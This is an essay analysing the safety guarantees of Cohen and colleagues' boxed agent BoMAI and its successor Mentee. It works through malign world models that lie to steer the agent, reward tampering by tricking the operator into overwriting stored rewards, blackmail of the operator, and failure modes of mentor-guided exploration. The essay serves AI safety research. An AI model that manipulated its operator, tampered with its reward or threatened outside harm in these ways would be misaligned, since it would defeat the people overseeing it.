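The models agree until episode 1,001, so the weights would still be 0.4 and 0.6 even if the mentor controlled all of the first thousand episodes. BoMAI also has no reason to call her during those episodes, because the expected information gain covers only the coming episode. Cohen's optional rule, which puts the mentor in charge for a fixed number of episodes at the start, helps only if that number is at least 1,001.

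Early exploration does eliminate world models that make wrong predictions early on. The true model remains, along with any false model whose predictions have matched it so far, and by then the agent is unlikely to call the mentor.

### The day of the lie

At the start of episode 1,001, the models disagree about both texts, so a single episode will show which model is right. The expected information gain under Cohen and colleagues' formula is therefore the full entropy of the weights, about 0.67. With η set to 1, BoMAI calls the mentor with a probability of about 0.67. If she comes, she prints A, which earns 0.5, and the malign model's weight drops to zero. If she doesn't, BoMAI prints B.

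A two in three chance of rescue is close to the best BoMAI can do here with η at 1. The table shows how the chance changes with the weights and the subject of the lie.

| False predictions | Weight on the malign model | Weight on models that are right today | Chance of calling the mentor (η = 1) | Chance that BoMAI prints B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| B only | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
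| A and B | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.992 |
| A and B | 0.001 | 0.999, spread over many models | 0.008 | 0.992 |

If the lie concerns only B, the mentor can't expose it, because she never prints B.

The bottom row is the strangest. A MAP model needs more weight than any other single model, which may still be very little. Suppose that the malign model has a weight of 0.001 and that more than a thousand others share the rest. The others disagree about distant matters, but all of them correctly predict today's rewards with certainty. The expected gain from calling the mentor is then

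−0.001 × ln 0.001 − 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.008

BoMAI therefore defers to the human mentor less than 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise it plans with the misleading world model. To guarantee that it defers, the designer would have to raise η to about 126, and BoMAI would then also defer over any other uncertainty with an expected information gain of 0.008 or more.

BoMAI uses the mixture to decide whether to call the mentor. The mixture gives the lie a probability of only 0.1 per cent, so BoMAI expects to learn almost nothing from calling her and doesn't call. But its MAP planner treats the lie as certain, which completely changes the plan. An agent that planned with the mixture would value B at 0.001 and A at almost 0.5, so it would print A.

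### How many lies can there be?

A MAP planner can also be misled by one malign model after another. Suppose the true model μ has a prior weight w(μ) of 2^−30, or about one in a billion. All the other models are malign, and each has slightly more weight than μ and makes one misleading prediction, in a different episode from the others. Because the weights sum to 1, there can be almost 1/w(μ) of these malign models, or about 1.07 billion.

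If the model with the most weight lies in episode 1, the next in episode 2, and so on, BoMAI prints B in almost every episode. In episode 1, it plans with the first model, prints B, earns 0 and rules that model out. The second model then has the most weight, and it is due to lie in episode 2. At one episode per second, this would last 34 years if BoMAI and the operator survived the first episode.

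The order is less contrived than it looks, because a model that isn't the MAP model has no influence on BoMAI's plan and would only lose posterior weight by lying. Reasoners who could work out the ranking would therefore wait to lie until their model became the MAP model.

The mentor barely interrupts the sequence. In episode 1, the expected information gain is about 0.00000002. It rises as BoMAI rules models out, but with η at 1, BoMAI calls her about 236 times on average over the whole sequence, so she prevents about 236 of the billion mistakes.

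A planner that used the mixture would do far better with the same models. The mixture gives any history at least w(μ) times the probability that the true model gives it. Its total log loss, the sum of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual outcome, can therefore exceed the true model's by at most ln(1/w(μ)), which is about 21 here. In the example, the mixture planner prints B only when the mixture gives the lie a probability of more than one third, and each such mistake adds at least 0.405 to the total, so it can make at most 51 of them, however the malign models are arranged. With the arrangement above, only the last two lies would succeed.

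Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter found the same gap in 2005 for discrete MDL (minimum description length), which amounts to predicting with the MAP model. They proved that its total squared error is at most a constant times 1/w(μ), whereas a mixture's grows only with the logarithm of 1/w(μ). They also showed that the larger bound can't be much improved in general, even when every hypothesis describes a biased coin. A MAP predictor can therefore accumulate this much error even when no model is built to mislead it. For some well-behaved sets of coins, though, it does about as well as a mixture.

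Hutter's 2009 theorem about MAP prediction doesn't conflict with the example, because it sets no date and a billion errors is a finite number.

A prior weight of 2^−30 for the true model is generous. With the earlier figure of 2^−1,000,000, the limit on the number of successful lies would have over 300,000 digits. The limit is lower if malign models hold only part of the prior. If they hold 1 per cent of it and the true model has 2^−30, at most about ten million of them can start with more weight than the true model. Cohen's later agents, Mentee and the one he designed with Ebtekar in 2026, plan with the mixture of models and so avoid the sequence of a billion lies.

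In 2019, however, Cohen thought that planning with the MAP model was safer than planning with a mixture. Malign models can combine their influence in a mixture, and he expected that a group with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the posterior could take over the world. For example, if models with a fiftieth of the weight predict 0 for A and 1 for B, the agent will choose B whenever the other models favour A by less than about 0.02. Under MAP planning, only the model with the most weight has any influence. Christiano doubted that this helped, because many models have nearly the same weight and small accidental differences in compression decide which comes first. In his view, choosing the MAP model is therefore much like drawing a model at random from the prior.

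Cohen's argument works for a single close decision on which the malign models agree, but not for malign models that take turns, because each needs to come first only once.

### What a lie costs

Christiano also gave the best argument in BoMAI's defence, which is similar to his point quoted earlier about models that are wrong about exploration. Whenever a malign model gets BoMAI to do something by predicting a result that doesn't follow, it loses weight relative to the true model. Only finitely many models start with more weight than the true one, so with probability 1 there is a last episode in which one of them causes trouble this way.

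Christiano noted that the argument depends on people running enough episodes before anything bad happens. Dai asked for a concrete limit on how long that would take, but added that the answer might be only academic if a single malign episode could lead to disaster.

Cohen didn't want to rely on trial and error with unsafe policies either. He had designed BoMAI so that the reasons for its eventual safety didn't require dangerous behaviour along the way. He argued that before BoMAI's predictions about its own policy become accurate, a dangerous model would have to be confused, and he compared the risk to that of a self-driving car. He couldn't think of a model that was both plausibly dangerous and plausibly the MAP model during this period, but he didn't put much weight on that because it had taken him months to notice an earlier problem of this kind.

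A lie may also lose the agent very little reward. Suppose that A earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.49, but the malign model gives B a probability of 0.51. BoMAI then prints B, losing an average of 0.01 per episode. If the malign model starts with twice the weight of the true one, BoMAI needs about 900 episodes on average to switch to the true model, because each result is nearly as likely under one model as under the other. Those 900 copies of B could do a great deal of harm that the reward doesn't reflect, because the operator doesn't score it.

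Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described a model that could steer BoMAI without losing any posterior weight. It predicts the correct reward for every text the mentor might print. Among all other texts, only its prediction for the one with the highest predicted reward has to be correct. Suppose the mentor's best text earns 0.5 and a hundred others earn 0.9. The model correctly predicts 0.9 for one of the hundred, chosen for its effects on the outside world, and predicts 0 for the other ninety-nine. BoMAI prints the chosen text and earns exactly the predicted reward. Neither BoMAI nor the mentor ever prints the other ninety-nine, so the false predictions are never tested and the model could remain the MAP model forever.

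The model's power is limited because the chosen text must be at least as good as the mentor's best. But many texts might meet that standard, and some could be harmful. Shah added that such a model could save computation because it doesn't have to work out the rewards of texts it leads BoMAI to ignore.

Cohen replied with a dilemma. If the model chooses its text for the sake of outside events, it has to simulate those events, and an assumption in his 2019 paper ruled out models that wasted computation in this way. If it doesn't, it has no designs on the outside world and is benign. Shah accepted this answer. It depended entirely on the assumption about computation, however, and neither further episodes nor the mentor would have exposed the model. (Cohen and colleagues have since replaced the assumption with one about memory, which the next section examines.)

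### Would malign models outweigh the truth?

All these examples give the malign model more prior weight than the true model, but Cohen disputed that it would have more. He compared program A, which predicts the operator by some efficient method, with program B, which simulates aliens who decide to use that method, runs it for them, and also computes when they should betray the agent. B does everything A does and more, so it is slower, and a prior that penalizes computation favours A.

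Dai answered that B might still be shorter, because a reasoner with a motive to invent a good method for predicting a human might take few bits to specify, even if the method itself would take many. He compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence that wants to go there, since a list of solutions to every problem on the way would be much longer. Cohen later awarded $120, his largest prize for a comment, to Dai's argument about how briefly one can describe simulated aliens who predict accurately.

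The difference in length matters because a prior based on program length halves a model's weight for each extra bit. If the betrayal adds 20 bits to an otherwise honest program, the honest version starts with about a million times the weight, and the malign version won't outrank it as long as both predict equally well. But if the shortest good predictor is a reasoner with motives of its own, the malign model starts with more weight than the honest one.

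Cohen expected simulated reasoners to be slow. He was 75 per cent confident that a program that had to simulate the evolution of life would run far slower than one that made the predictions directly, and 97 per cent confident that running an algorithm on a simulated machine would at least double the time it took. Christiano replied that a program could let the simulated aliens write code and then hand control to that code, which would run at full speed. Dai pointed out that some programming languages don't allow this, and Christiano agreed that whether this was possible depended on the choice of machine.

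Dai then suggested writing the slowest parts of the prediction method into the program in advance. Cohen thought this would make the malign program longer, since writing in the whole method would produce the honest program plus a betrayal. Christiano thought it would be enough to write in the innermost part of one loop, where a program spends most of its time. Cohen asked for an example of such a loop but did not get one.

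Christiano also compared the malign model with the fast approximations that Cohen hoped would win. The basic laws of physics may have a short description, while a fast, accurate shortcut for predicting people may need a much longer one. A reasoner can start from the short description and work out the shortcut. Cohen replied that a program that did science honestly would be shorter than one that did science and then betrayed the agent. Christiano agreed that the prior included honest scientific reasoning, but he saw no good argument for safety unless the prior depended only on running time, not simplicity. Such a prior would penalize all reasoning, including honest reasoning.

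Neither side proved its case. Cohen is right that, at least in theory, every world model that waits before it lies has an honest counterpart. But his argument works only if the counterpart is simpler, and a reasoner's motives may help make its program short, as with the stranded robot.

Christiano also objected that the prior in the first version of Cohen's paper penalized the time a model took to run, but not the time it took to produce the model's description. A program could calculate the predictions for an enormous number of episodes in advance and store them in a table, and doing so would take only a few more bits. The speed penalty would then have no effect until long after BoMAI had become extremely intelligent. Cohen conceded the point because he put the chance that malign reasoners would dominate this prior at perhaps one in five, which was far too high.

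Dai also argued that any fixed penalty on computation, whose strength depends on a constant β, applies only once, whereas evidence for a more accurate model builds up with every episode. BoMAI would therefore move on to slower and slower models however severe the penalty was, and each new one might be malign. Cohen answered that, under his assumptions, a single sufficiently strict β dealt with all the malign models at once. He advised starting with a penalty that was too strict and then relaxing it, because too strict a penalty would leave BoMAI useless but harmless. Dai objected that nobody would know how far they could relax the penalty before BoMAI became unsafe, and that they couldn't safely find out by trial and error.

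Cohen changed the prior twice after this discussion. The current version penalizes memory instead of time because, as Cohen and colleagues explain, their proof that BoMAI becomes unambitious requires a limit on how much information a model can store. This penalty should greatly lower the prior weight of a model that has to hold a whole civilization in memory. It lowers the weight of a compact reasoner less, and a reasoner that could predict the operator with less memory than a faithful simulation of him would still start with more weight than the true model.

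## Does exploration make the agent unambitious, or does the prior?

An agent is unambitious if, according to its own world model, it has nothing to gain from influencing the outside world. The sealed room makes outside influence useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI's MAP model may not reflect this. Cohen and colleagues describe a world model that fits all the evidence and still gives BoMAI a reason to interfere outside the room.

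### Rewards in a computer's memory

The operator enters a reward, and the computer stores it. One world model, the operator model, predicts the number he enters. Another, the memory model, predicts the number that ends up in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever altered the memory, these numbers have always matched, so both models fit the history equally well. Their predictions differ only for a text that would trick the operator so that, after he leaves, he starts a process that overwrites the stored reward.

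Suppose that text A earns 0.6 under both models. Text C, which would set off the tampering, earns 0.3 under the operator model and 1 under the memory model. The mentor always prints A, and BoMAI knows this. (This example and the later ones in this section are illustrations based on the published definitions.)

Watching the mentor print A would leave the weights unchanged, so the expected information gain is zero and BoMAI never calls her. The prior alone therefore determines what BoMAI does. If the memory model starts with more weight, BoMAI prints C in the first episode. If the operator model does, BoMAI prints A and the weights never change.

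The mentor could reveal a difference between the models only by printing C, which would mean starting the tampering herself. Even that might mislead BoMAI, because it learns from the rewards its computer has stored. If the tampering worked, the stored reward would be 1, as the memory model predicted, and Bayes' rule would give that model more weight. The memory model would lose weight only if the tampering failed. Cohen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that nobody has tampered with the computer, an assumption they say all results in computer science share.

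### Freezing the outside world

The draft that Cohen first posted with *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* dealt with the memory model partly by physical means, using an "amnesia antechamber" meant to make the operator forget the episode. The published versions replace this with a prior that penalizes memory use.

In these versions, each world model is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes the predicted observations and rewards on a third. It also has two tapes for working memory, one limited to ℓ cells and the other unlimited.

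During an episode, the machine can read actions and write predictions, but it can't move along the unlimited tape, so it has to work with the ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape but can't write predictions.

This arrangement suits the true environment because the room is sealed. During an episode, a model of that environment only has to simulate the room, which has a finite number of possible states. It can leave the outside world frozen on the unlimited tape and compute what happened there after the episode ends. The memory model's rewards depend on what the operator will do once he leaves, but it has to output them before the episode ends, so it has to compute part of the outside world's future on the limited tape.

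The prior penalizes this extra work. If a machine has S computation states (its possible internal settings), its weight is proportional to

β^(ℓ + log₂ S) / (S² · N_S)

where N_S is the number of machines with S states. The denominator favours simple machines, and the exponent is what Cohen and colleagues call the model's space. In the 2020 version by Cohen and colleagues, the exponent was just ℓ. The 2021 version adds log₂ S because doubling the number of states gives a machine as much extra storage as one more cell.

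Suppose the memory model's program is simpler, so that without a memory penalty its weight would be 2^20 (about a million) times the operator model's. The table shows this ratio when the prior penalizes memory.

| Space the memory model needs | β = 1/2 | β = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cells more than the operator model | 1,024 | about 10^−24 |
| The same | about 1 million | about 1 million |
| 1 cell less | about 2 million | about 1 billion |

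If the memory model needs more space than the true model, a small enough β can overcome any advantage it has in simplicity. If it needs less, a small β increases its advantage. The remedy therefore depends on whether every model of this kind needs more space than the true one.

BoMAI's lack of ambition also depends on the box. One reader asked whether the box has to work, or whether BoMAI only has to believe that it does. If information leaked out and came back in time to affect the rewards, an accurate model of the environment would need memory for outside events. A model that left them out would use less memory but make wrong predictions, and BoMAI would eventually learn to reject it. The prior can encourage the belief that the outside world doesn't matter during an episode, but it can't maintain that belief if it is false and the evidence keeps contradicting it.

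### What makes a model benign?

Cohen and colleagues need a precise way to separate models like the operator model from models like the memory model, so they compare each model's outputs with what they call real-world features. They can't ask whether outside events cause a model's rewards, because a model is a program and its outputs aren't events in the real world.

A feature assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the world. One example is the reward the operator has entered since BoMAI's last action. A world model models a feature if its predicted reward has the same probability distribution as the feature at every timestep, for every sequence of actions. The model is benign if it models some feature that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions.

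The operator model is benign because the operator chooses his score inside the sealed room. His score may still depend on the outside effects of earlier episodes, such as the failure of an experiment that BoMAI proposed last week. The memory model is not meant to be benign, because its reward depends on what the operator does after the current episode.

The word "benign" is misleading because a benign model can still reward BoMAI for manipulating the operator. When a commenter pointed this out, Cohen agreed that the design guarantees nothing about what happens to the operator. He later changed "benign" to "unambitious" in the paper's title.

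The definition also seems too permissive. Suppose a model bases reward on how strongly the operator believes, while still in the room, that the memory will later hold a 1. His belief is a fact about his brain during the episode, so the model counts as benign. But if he is good at predicting his own behaviour, the surest way to give him this belief is to print the text that will lead him to tamper with the memory. BoMAI would then print C even though its model gave it no incentive to influence the outside world.

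A contrived feature causes even more trouble, much as in the grue problem. The feature "1 if the screen shows C, and otherwise the operator's score" depends only on the room and exactly matches the memory model's rewards in the example, so the definition, taken literally, counts that model as benign.

The definition needs some limit on what counts as a feature. The 2019 draft seems to have had one, since Cohen answered a commenter's worry that there might be features arbitrarily close to the intended one by saying that there are only finitely many short English sentences. But the published definition allows any function of the world's state. The rest of this section assumes a sensible restriction that rules out features like the one about C.

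### A proof without a mentor

The Space Requirements Assumption is that, with probability 1, every world model that is accurate enough on-policy but not benign uses more space than the true environment. To be accurate enough, a model must give every possible event in the agent's whole future a probability within some small ε of the true one, given the policy the agent actually follows. A model that made the same small error in every episode would fail, so the assumption applies only to models that are almost perfect about what BoMAI will actually experience.

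The Eventual Benignity Theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI's MAP model is benign from some episode onward approaches 1. The proof has three steps:

1. By Hutter's theorem on MAP prediction, BoMAI's MAP model eventually becomes accurate enough on-policy, with probability 1.
2. If β is small, the MAP model probably needs no more space than the true environment. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues combine all the models that need more space into a single average model. If the true environment's prior weight is more than c times the weight of this whole group, the chance that the group keeps overtaking it is less than 1/c. Reducing β makes c as large as one likes.
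3. By the Space Requirements Assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign would need more space than the true environment. Step 2 rules this out, so the MAP model is benign.

None of these steps uses the mentor. Hutter's theorem holds whatever policy the agent follows, and so does the result about space. If BoMAI never explored, or if random typing replaced the mentor, BoMAI would lose its guarantee of earning at least as much reward as a human mentor, but its MAP model would still become benign under the same assumptions.

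The prior and ordinary learning also take effect at different times. A small β favours the true environment over larger models before the first episode, and by a standard inequality, the chance that they ever overtake it is at most 1/c. The theorem is about eventual behaviour because BoMAI needs time to become accurate on-policy. Until then, its MAP model could be small, inaccurate and not benign.

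### What a small β costs

The theorem doesn't identify a safe value of β. The right value depends on how complex the true environment is and how much extra space its closest rivals need, and nobody knows either.

Suppose that the simplicity part of the prior multiplies the true environment's weight by 2^−1,000, which is generous because it corresponds to a program of about 125 bytes. Suppose also that every model that uses more space than the true environment uses at least one more cell. For the true environment to outweigh all these models by a thousand to one, β has to be about 2^−1,011. If the true environment uses a million cells, its prior weight is then below 10^−304,000,000.

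Such a small weight makes the bound on calls to the mentor even less useful. The guarantees of unambitiousness and limited exploration are compatible in the limit, but at any finite time, strengthening the first weakens the second.

### Ten test environments

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption in OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments for reinforcement learning. They measured an environment's size by the number of variables in its state, and an agent's memory by the width of its neural network's largest hidden layer. For each environment, they took the smallest network among the agents that scored above the median on the public leaderboard in September 2019. They left out environments where the agent sees raw pixels, and several others had no suitable agent.

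| Environment | State dimension | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger environments generally have wider networks, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 in these figures. But the two versions of BipedalWalker have the same dimension, and their networks differ in width by a factor of four. The hardcore version has a harder course, so network width may reflect task difficulty as much as environment size. Pendulum has one more dimension than MountainCarContinuous but a network less than half as wide.

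The networks are also a poor substitute for world models. Many of them come from methods such as deep Q-learning, which learn what actions to take without learning to predict the environment. The assumption is also about the smallest programs that could do the task, and the designers who chose the networks' widths may not have tried to make them as small as possible.

A general trend couldn't establish the assumption, because a single small model that isn't benign could make it false. A more relevant test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, since the memory model has to represent the room and part of the outside world. Cohen and colleagues suggest this as a next step but had found no data for it. They call their evidence "preliminary" and say it mostly shows that researchers can test the assumption empirically.

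### Could an ambitious model need less memory?

The most natural objection is that modeling the outside world could help predict the operator, since he will probably think about what he is going to do after he leaves, and those thoughts may affect what he types. Commenters including the machine learning researcher David Krueger raised this in the forum discussion against the 2019 assumption, which concerned wasted computation, but the objection also applies to memory. If the true environment already has to represent the operator's plans during the episode, the memory model could use the same representation to predict his later actions with little extra memory.

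Cohen accepted that some of the work might be reusable, but said his argument required only that simulating the later events wasn't perfectly useful, so that less computation could produce the same predictions. He didn't expect the operator to imagine every outside event that a model would need to get right. The first commenter responded by describing a fractal world in which every detail of one possible future turns up inside another, and suggested that ruling out such cases would take specific assumptions about physics.

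Cohen's reply works against a model that needs to simulate more than the operator imagines, but less well against a rough memory model. BoMAI never prints C while the operator model determines its actions, so a false prediction about C can be as crude as "if he intends to change the memory, the reward is 1". This prediction needs hardly any simulation of the outside world. It may still need slightly more space than the truth, in which case a small enough β would exclude it.

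The unlimited tape creates another difficulty. The prior penalizes only the space a model uses during episodes, so a model could store a simulated civilization on the unlimited tape without penalty, as long as the civilization stayed frozen until the episode ended. Between episodes, the civilization could take as long as it liked to study the operator and design a compact way to predict him. It could then leave the result on the limited tape, along with one text it wanted BoMAI to print.

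An honest version of the same model would need less space because it wouldn't include that note. But the assumption compares each model with the true environment, which has to predict the operator's response to every text. A model like Rohin Shah's, which doesn't compute the rewards for most texts, might need less space than the true environment, even with the note, if the responses to those texts were the hardest to predict. It could then be accurate on-policy without being benign, and a smaller β would increase its advantage over the true environment.

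Cohen's answer to Shah relied on the 2019 assumption about wasted computation. The current prior does not penalize computation between episodes, so that answer no longer covers this case. A practical obstacle remains, because the model would have to select its text before the operator asked the exact question. It could store several texts for different questions, but each would take up more of the limited tape. Whether the savings would outweigh the extra tape use is unknown, and the Gym figures don't help answer this.

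### Is the prior necessary either?

Christiano doubted that the theorem needed special treatment of memory, telling Cohen, "You probably don't need the memory trick to establish the theorem itself." By his earlier argument about false predictions, the memory model loses weight each time BoMAI prints C and the predicted reward fails to arrive, so BoMAI eventually stops printing C, even with an ordinary prior.

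He is right about the limit if every attempt at tampering fails. A single success would put a 1 in the record and support the memory model, so his argument also assumes that the memory stays intact. Cohen wanted BoMAI's predictions about untried actions to become benign "without ever being tested", rather than through trial and error.

The prior is valuable because it can make BoMAI disbelieve in the benefits of tampering before BoMAI has tried it, which neither a cautious mentor nor on-policy learning can do in the example. Christiano also warned that many other things resemble memory and could cause the same problem. For instance, a model might identify the reward with whatever an auditor writes in a logbook a week later. The space penalty applies to all such models, provided they need more space, so the designer doesn't have to think of each one.

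The mentor may still help indirectly by making the Space Requirements Assumption more plausible. The assumption covers models that are accurate on-policy, which is easy to achieve if the policy is monotonous. If BoMAI printed A forever, a tiny program that modeled only how the operator responds to A would be accurate enough, whatever it predicted about C. This program would probably need less space than the true environment, so the assumption would fail. The published proof nevertheless applies the assumption to every policy.

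If the mentor prints many different texts and BoMAI keeps deferring to her, a model has to represent more of the operator's behavior to stay accurate, and it has fewer ways to save space by leaving out what he might do. Nobody has shown how much variety would be enough, and the exploration rule adds no variety if the mentor always prints A.

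## Is the exploration safe, and is the agent safe when it is not exploring?

BoMAI's prior protects against an agent that seeks influence outside its room. An agent without that aim can still do harm by mistake. The mentor protects against mistakes, but only while the agent explores, which it does less and less often.

### What the mentor has to be good at

An exploratory action is as safe as the mentor who chooses it. Cohen and colleagues avoid calling the mentor an expert, because their results hold even for one who earns little reward. The mentor only has to avoid the disaster the designers fear, so they would want a pilot for an agent that flies planes and a surgeon for one that operates on patients. An existing program could also be the mentor if people trusted it with the task, and the new agent might then learn to outperform it.

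Suppose a careful mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal crash each time she drives. (This example and the later ones apply the published definitions but don't appear in the papers.) If she drove every day, the chance of a fatal crash within a thousand days would be about 10 per cent. An agent that rarely calls her is less exposed to her mistakes. With the bound of 2.5 from the earlier example, BoMAI would call her at most 50 times on average in its first thousand episodes, so her driving would add at most half a percentage point of risk. Over a million episodes, the limits are about 1,600 calls and 16 per cent. These figures cover only the mentor's driving, and the agent drives on all the other days.

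A human could instead watch the agent and veto its dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues accept that this would be better if she could recognize every dangerous action in time, since it would barely interfere with an agent that was otherwise doing well. But a mentor can avoid dangerous actions without recognizing them. For example, a pilot may not know which sequence of forty switch settings would shut down every engine, but she is very unlikely to enter it by accident.

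This protection comes from the mentor's habits, so it depends on how well they suit her surroundings. A driver from a hot country might mistake a snow-covered lake for a field. The deferral rule probably makes this problem worse. The agent is most likely to defer when the expected information gain is high, which happens when it can't predict what the mentor will do or what will happen next. The mentor may be just as unsure in those situations, because her experience is least useful there.

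### Taking over halfway

People usually trust a driver because of how she handles situations she got into herself. But an agent that defers to her can put her in situations she would have avoided. Mentee can defer at any timestep, so it might drive a hundred metres onto the ice before handing her the wheel, at which point the ice may break whether she drives on or turns back.

The theorems still apply, because the mentor's policy includes what she would do after every possible history, even if she would act badly. But the designers now need a mentor who can get out of dangerous situations, who is harder to find than one who can avoid them. BoMAI hands control to the mentor only between episodes, but even then she may have to write to an operator whom BoMAI has already misled.

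Mentee can also take back control at a bad moment. It decides at random whether to defer at every timestep, so if the probability of deferring stays at 20 per cent, the mentor has only about a 1 in 600 chance of keeping control for the next four steps. Some manoeuvres, such as overtaking a lorry, are safe only if the driver finishes them. A mentor who pulls out to overtake could lose control a moment later to an agent with false beliefs about overtaking. Her exploration is safe only if she knows this can happen and avoids starting anything she might not finish. BoMAI's mentor doesn't have this problem within an episode, because she controls the whole episode.

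### The agent's own choices

The agent chooses its exploiting actions without the mentor. If it overestimates the value of driving on the frozen lake and the mentor never goes near the lake, the agent drives onto the ice with its first exploiting action.

Cohen and colleagues draw a comparison with parents, who protect a child until her beliefs are accurate enough that she will never mistake a deadly risk for one worth taking. Such accuracy would make exploitation safe, but the theorems guarantee far less. They show only that the agent's predictions about the mentor's policy and its own policy become accurate in the limit, so the agent may learn that its own plan is deadly by carrying it out.

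Accurate beliefs wouldn't make BoMAI harmless either. It earns reward by convincing the operator, so it has an incentive to print a convincing answer whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error. If a proposal proved faulty, a better-informed team could return and ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal, which would make them better judges of the one after that. This works if they find the fault before anyone does something irreversible with the proposal.

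"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" presents blackmail as a more serious concern. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no incentive to call off the threat afterwards. The paper gives two reasons for not considering this extremely dangerous. First, BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, so he could defeat the threat by doing nothing after he left. Second, a threat of worldwide catastrophe would probably not be the most credible one available. But doing nothing is hard if BoMAI has influenced the operator without his noticing, because he has to do something when he goes home and may not know which actions to avoid.

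### Why the reward theorem survives a disaster

BoMAI's human-level theorem states that, with probability 1,

lim inf [ V(π^B | h) − V(π^h | h) ] ≥ 0

as the number of episodes grows. Here h is the actual history before the current episode, π^B is BoMAI's whole policy (including its calls to the mentor), and π^h is the mentor's policy. V is the reward that a policy would earn on average in the true environment during the episode. This is the guarantee described earlier, that BoMAI falls short of the mentor by any given margin only finitely often.

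The same h appears in both terms. Suppose the mentor would earn 0.5 a day on the main road, but the agent drives through the ice on the first day and every later reward is 0. From the second day, h includes the sunken car, so the mentor would also earn 0 from there. The difference stays at 0, and the inequality holds forever. Compared with a mentor who had driven from the first day, however, the agent would be about 500 units of reward behind after a thousand days.

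Less severe damage also lowers the standard the agent has to meet. If the agent wrecks the gearbox and permanently halves every reward, it only has to match a mentor who earns 0.25.

A disaster may not lower the agent's measured value even when it happens. Mentee's theorem uses discounted future reward, so Mentee's value is well below the mentor's on the morning it drives onto the lake. But the theorem allows finitely many mornings like this, and one is enough for a disaster. BoMAI's V, by contrast, covers only the current episode. Suppose BoMAI prints a text that earns 0.6 today but leads the operator to destroy his laboratory tonight, after which nothing earns any reward. The mentor's text would have earned 0.5. By the theorem's measure, BoMAI is 0.1 better than its mentor today and equal to her from tomorrow on, so the comparison never includes the loss of the laboratory.

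In a more extreme case from the Inq paper, Cohen and colleagues imagine an agent that kills itself on the first timestep and then gets a reward of 0 whatever it does. This agent is asymptotically optimal but, as they remark, not very useful. They add that no agent can guarantee bounded regret across many environments with different traps.

An agent with a mentor could meet a stricter standard by always deferring to her. From the first day, it would earn exactly what she would have earned and cause no disasters of its own. Cohen and colleagues mention this trivial solution but reject it because the agent could never outperform her and would take up all of her time. To outperform her or save her time, the agent has to take actions that she hasn't chosen.

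### The case for the first episodes

The theorem about unambitiousness also concerns the long run, which is little comfort if the disaster comes in episode 3. Cohen and colleagues therefore offer an informal argument about the early period, which they had already made in the 2020 version of the paper:

1. To be dangerous, BoMAI needs a well-informed plan that involves the outside world.
2. It never observes the outside world directly, so it takes a long time to form an accurate picture of it.
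3. It quickly learns that it gets no more reward in an episode once the door opens, and mentored episodes can drill this in.
4. An agent that believes this has no use for plans about the outside world, so BoMAI loses its motive before it becomes capable enough to be dangerous.

They also doubt that an agent would end up unambitious with high probability by accident, and they take the result as a sign that "everything is conspiring to make the agent unambitious" throughout its life. They call all this "hand-waving".

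The claim that BoMAI would learn about the door quickly is probably right. Suppose a false model treats the door as irrelevant and assigns a probability of 1/2 to a reward of 0 at each remaining timestep. If the operator opens the door with ten timesteps left, BoMAI records ten zeros. The true model assigned this outcome a probability of 1 and the false model 1 in 1,024, so a single demonstration shifts the odds about a thousandfold toward the true model.

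The operator can open the door in any episode, so BoMAI can learn this lesson without the mentor. But she can help by writing many different texts before he opens it, which gives BoMAI evidence that the rule doesn't depend on what is on the screen. The exploration rule doesn't guarantee that she goes first, so the designers would need something like Cohen's optional rule about the first episodes to ensure it.

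The lesson also provides no evidence against some dangerous models. The memory model from the previous section predicts the same ten zeros, so even a thousand demonstrations wouldn't count against it.

Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument. The operator may type a great deal about the outside world, and the speculation about cancer research depends on this. Cohen and colleagues also note that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists without seeing it. The designers could withhold data about the outside world until BoMAI had learned about the door, but the algorithm doesn't ensure this, so safety would depend on how they ran the system.

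Christiano and Dai's objection also weakens this step, because the simulated reasoners it describes may work out a lot without relying on what BoMAI sees on the screen. Cohen answers that a dangerous model would still be confused at this stage. A severe memory penalty gives this answer some support, because BoMAI would start with tiny models that have little room to compute an elaborate plan during an episode. But a tiny, inaccurate model might still favour a harmful text by chance.

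Eventual safety doesn't imply safety throughout, since an agent that was ambitious for a million episodes and unambitious from then on would also satisfy the theorem. The argument is a good reason to begin with demonstrations of the door and very little data, but it doesn't establish that the first exploiting episode is safe.

### An agent without episodes

None of this applies to Mentee, which has no sealed room and no episode that ends when a door opens. It plans for rewards into the indefinite future, so influence over the world could be useful to it. Cohen and colleagues designed it to explore safely and didn't try to make it unambitious.

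At each timestep, Mentee does the following:

1. It updates its weights on the world models and the mentor's possible policies, as BoMAI does.
2. For each burst length m, it calculates how much it expects to learn about the world and the mentor if she chooses the next m actions.
3. It adds these expected gains to ones from recent timesteps, as in the formula below, and makes a random draw to decide whether to defer.
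4. If it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward according to its Bayes mixture.

The probability of deferring is

p = Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{ 1, (η/m) · V(m, k) }

where V(m, k) is the expected gain from an m-step burst as it stood k timesteps ago. The sum runs over every burst length m and every k from 0 to m − 1, as far back as the history goes. Apart from the extra division by m, this is close to Inq's schedule, with the mentor's expected behaviour in place of the most informative expedition.

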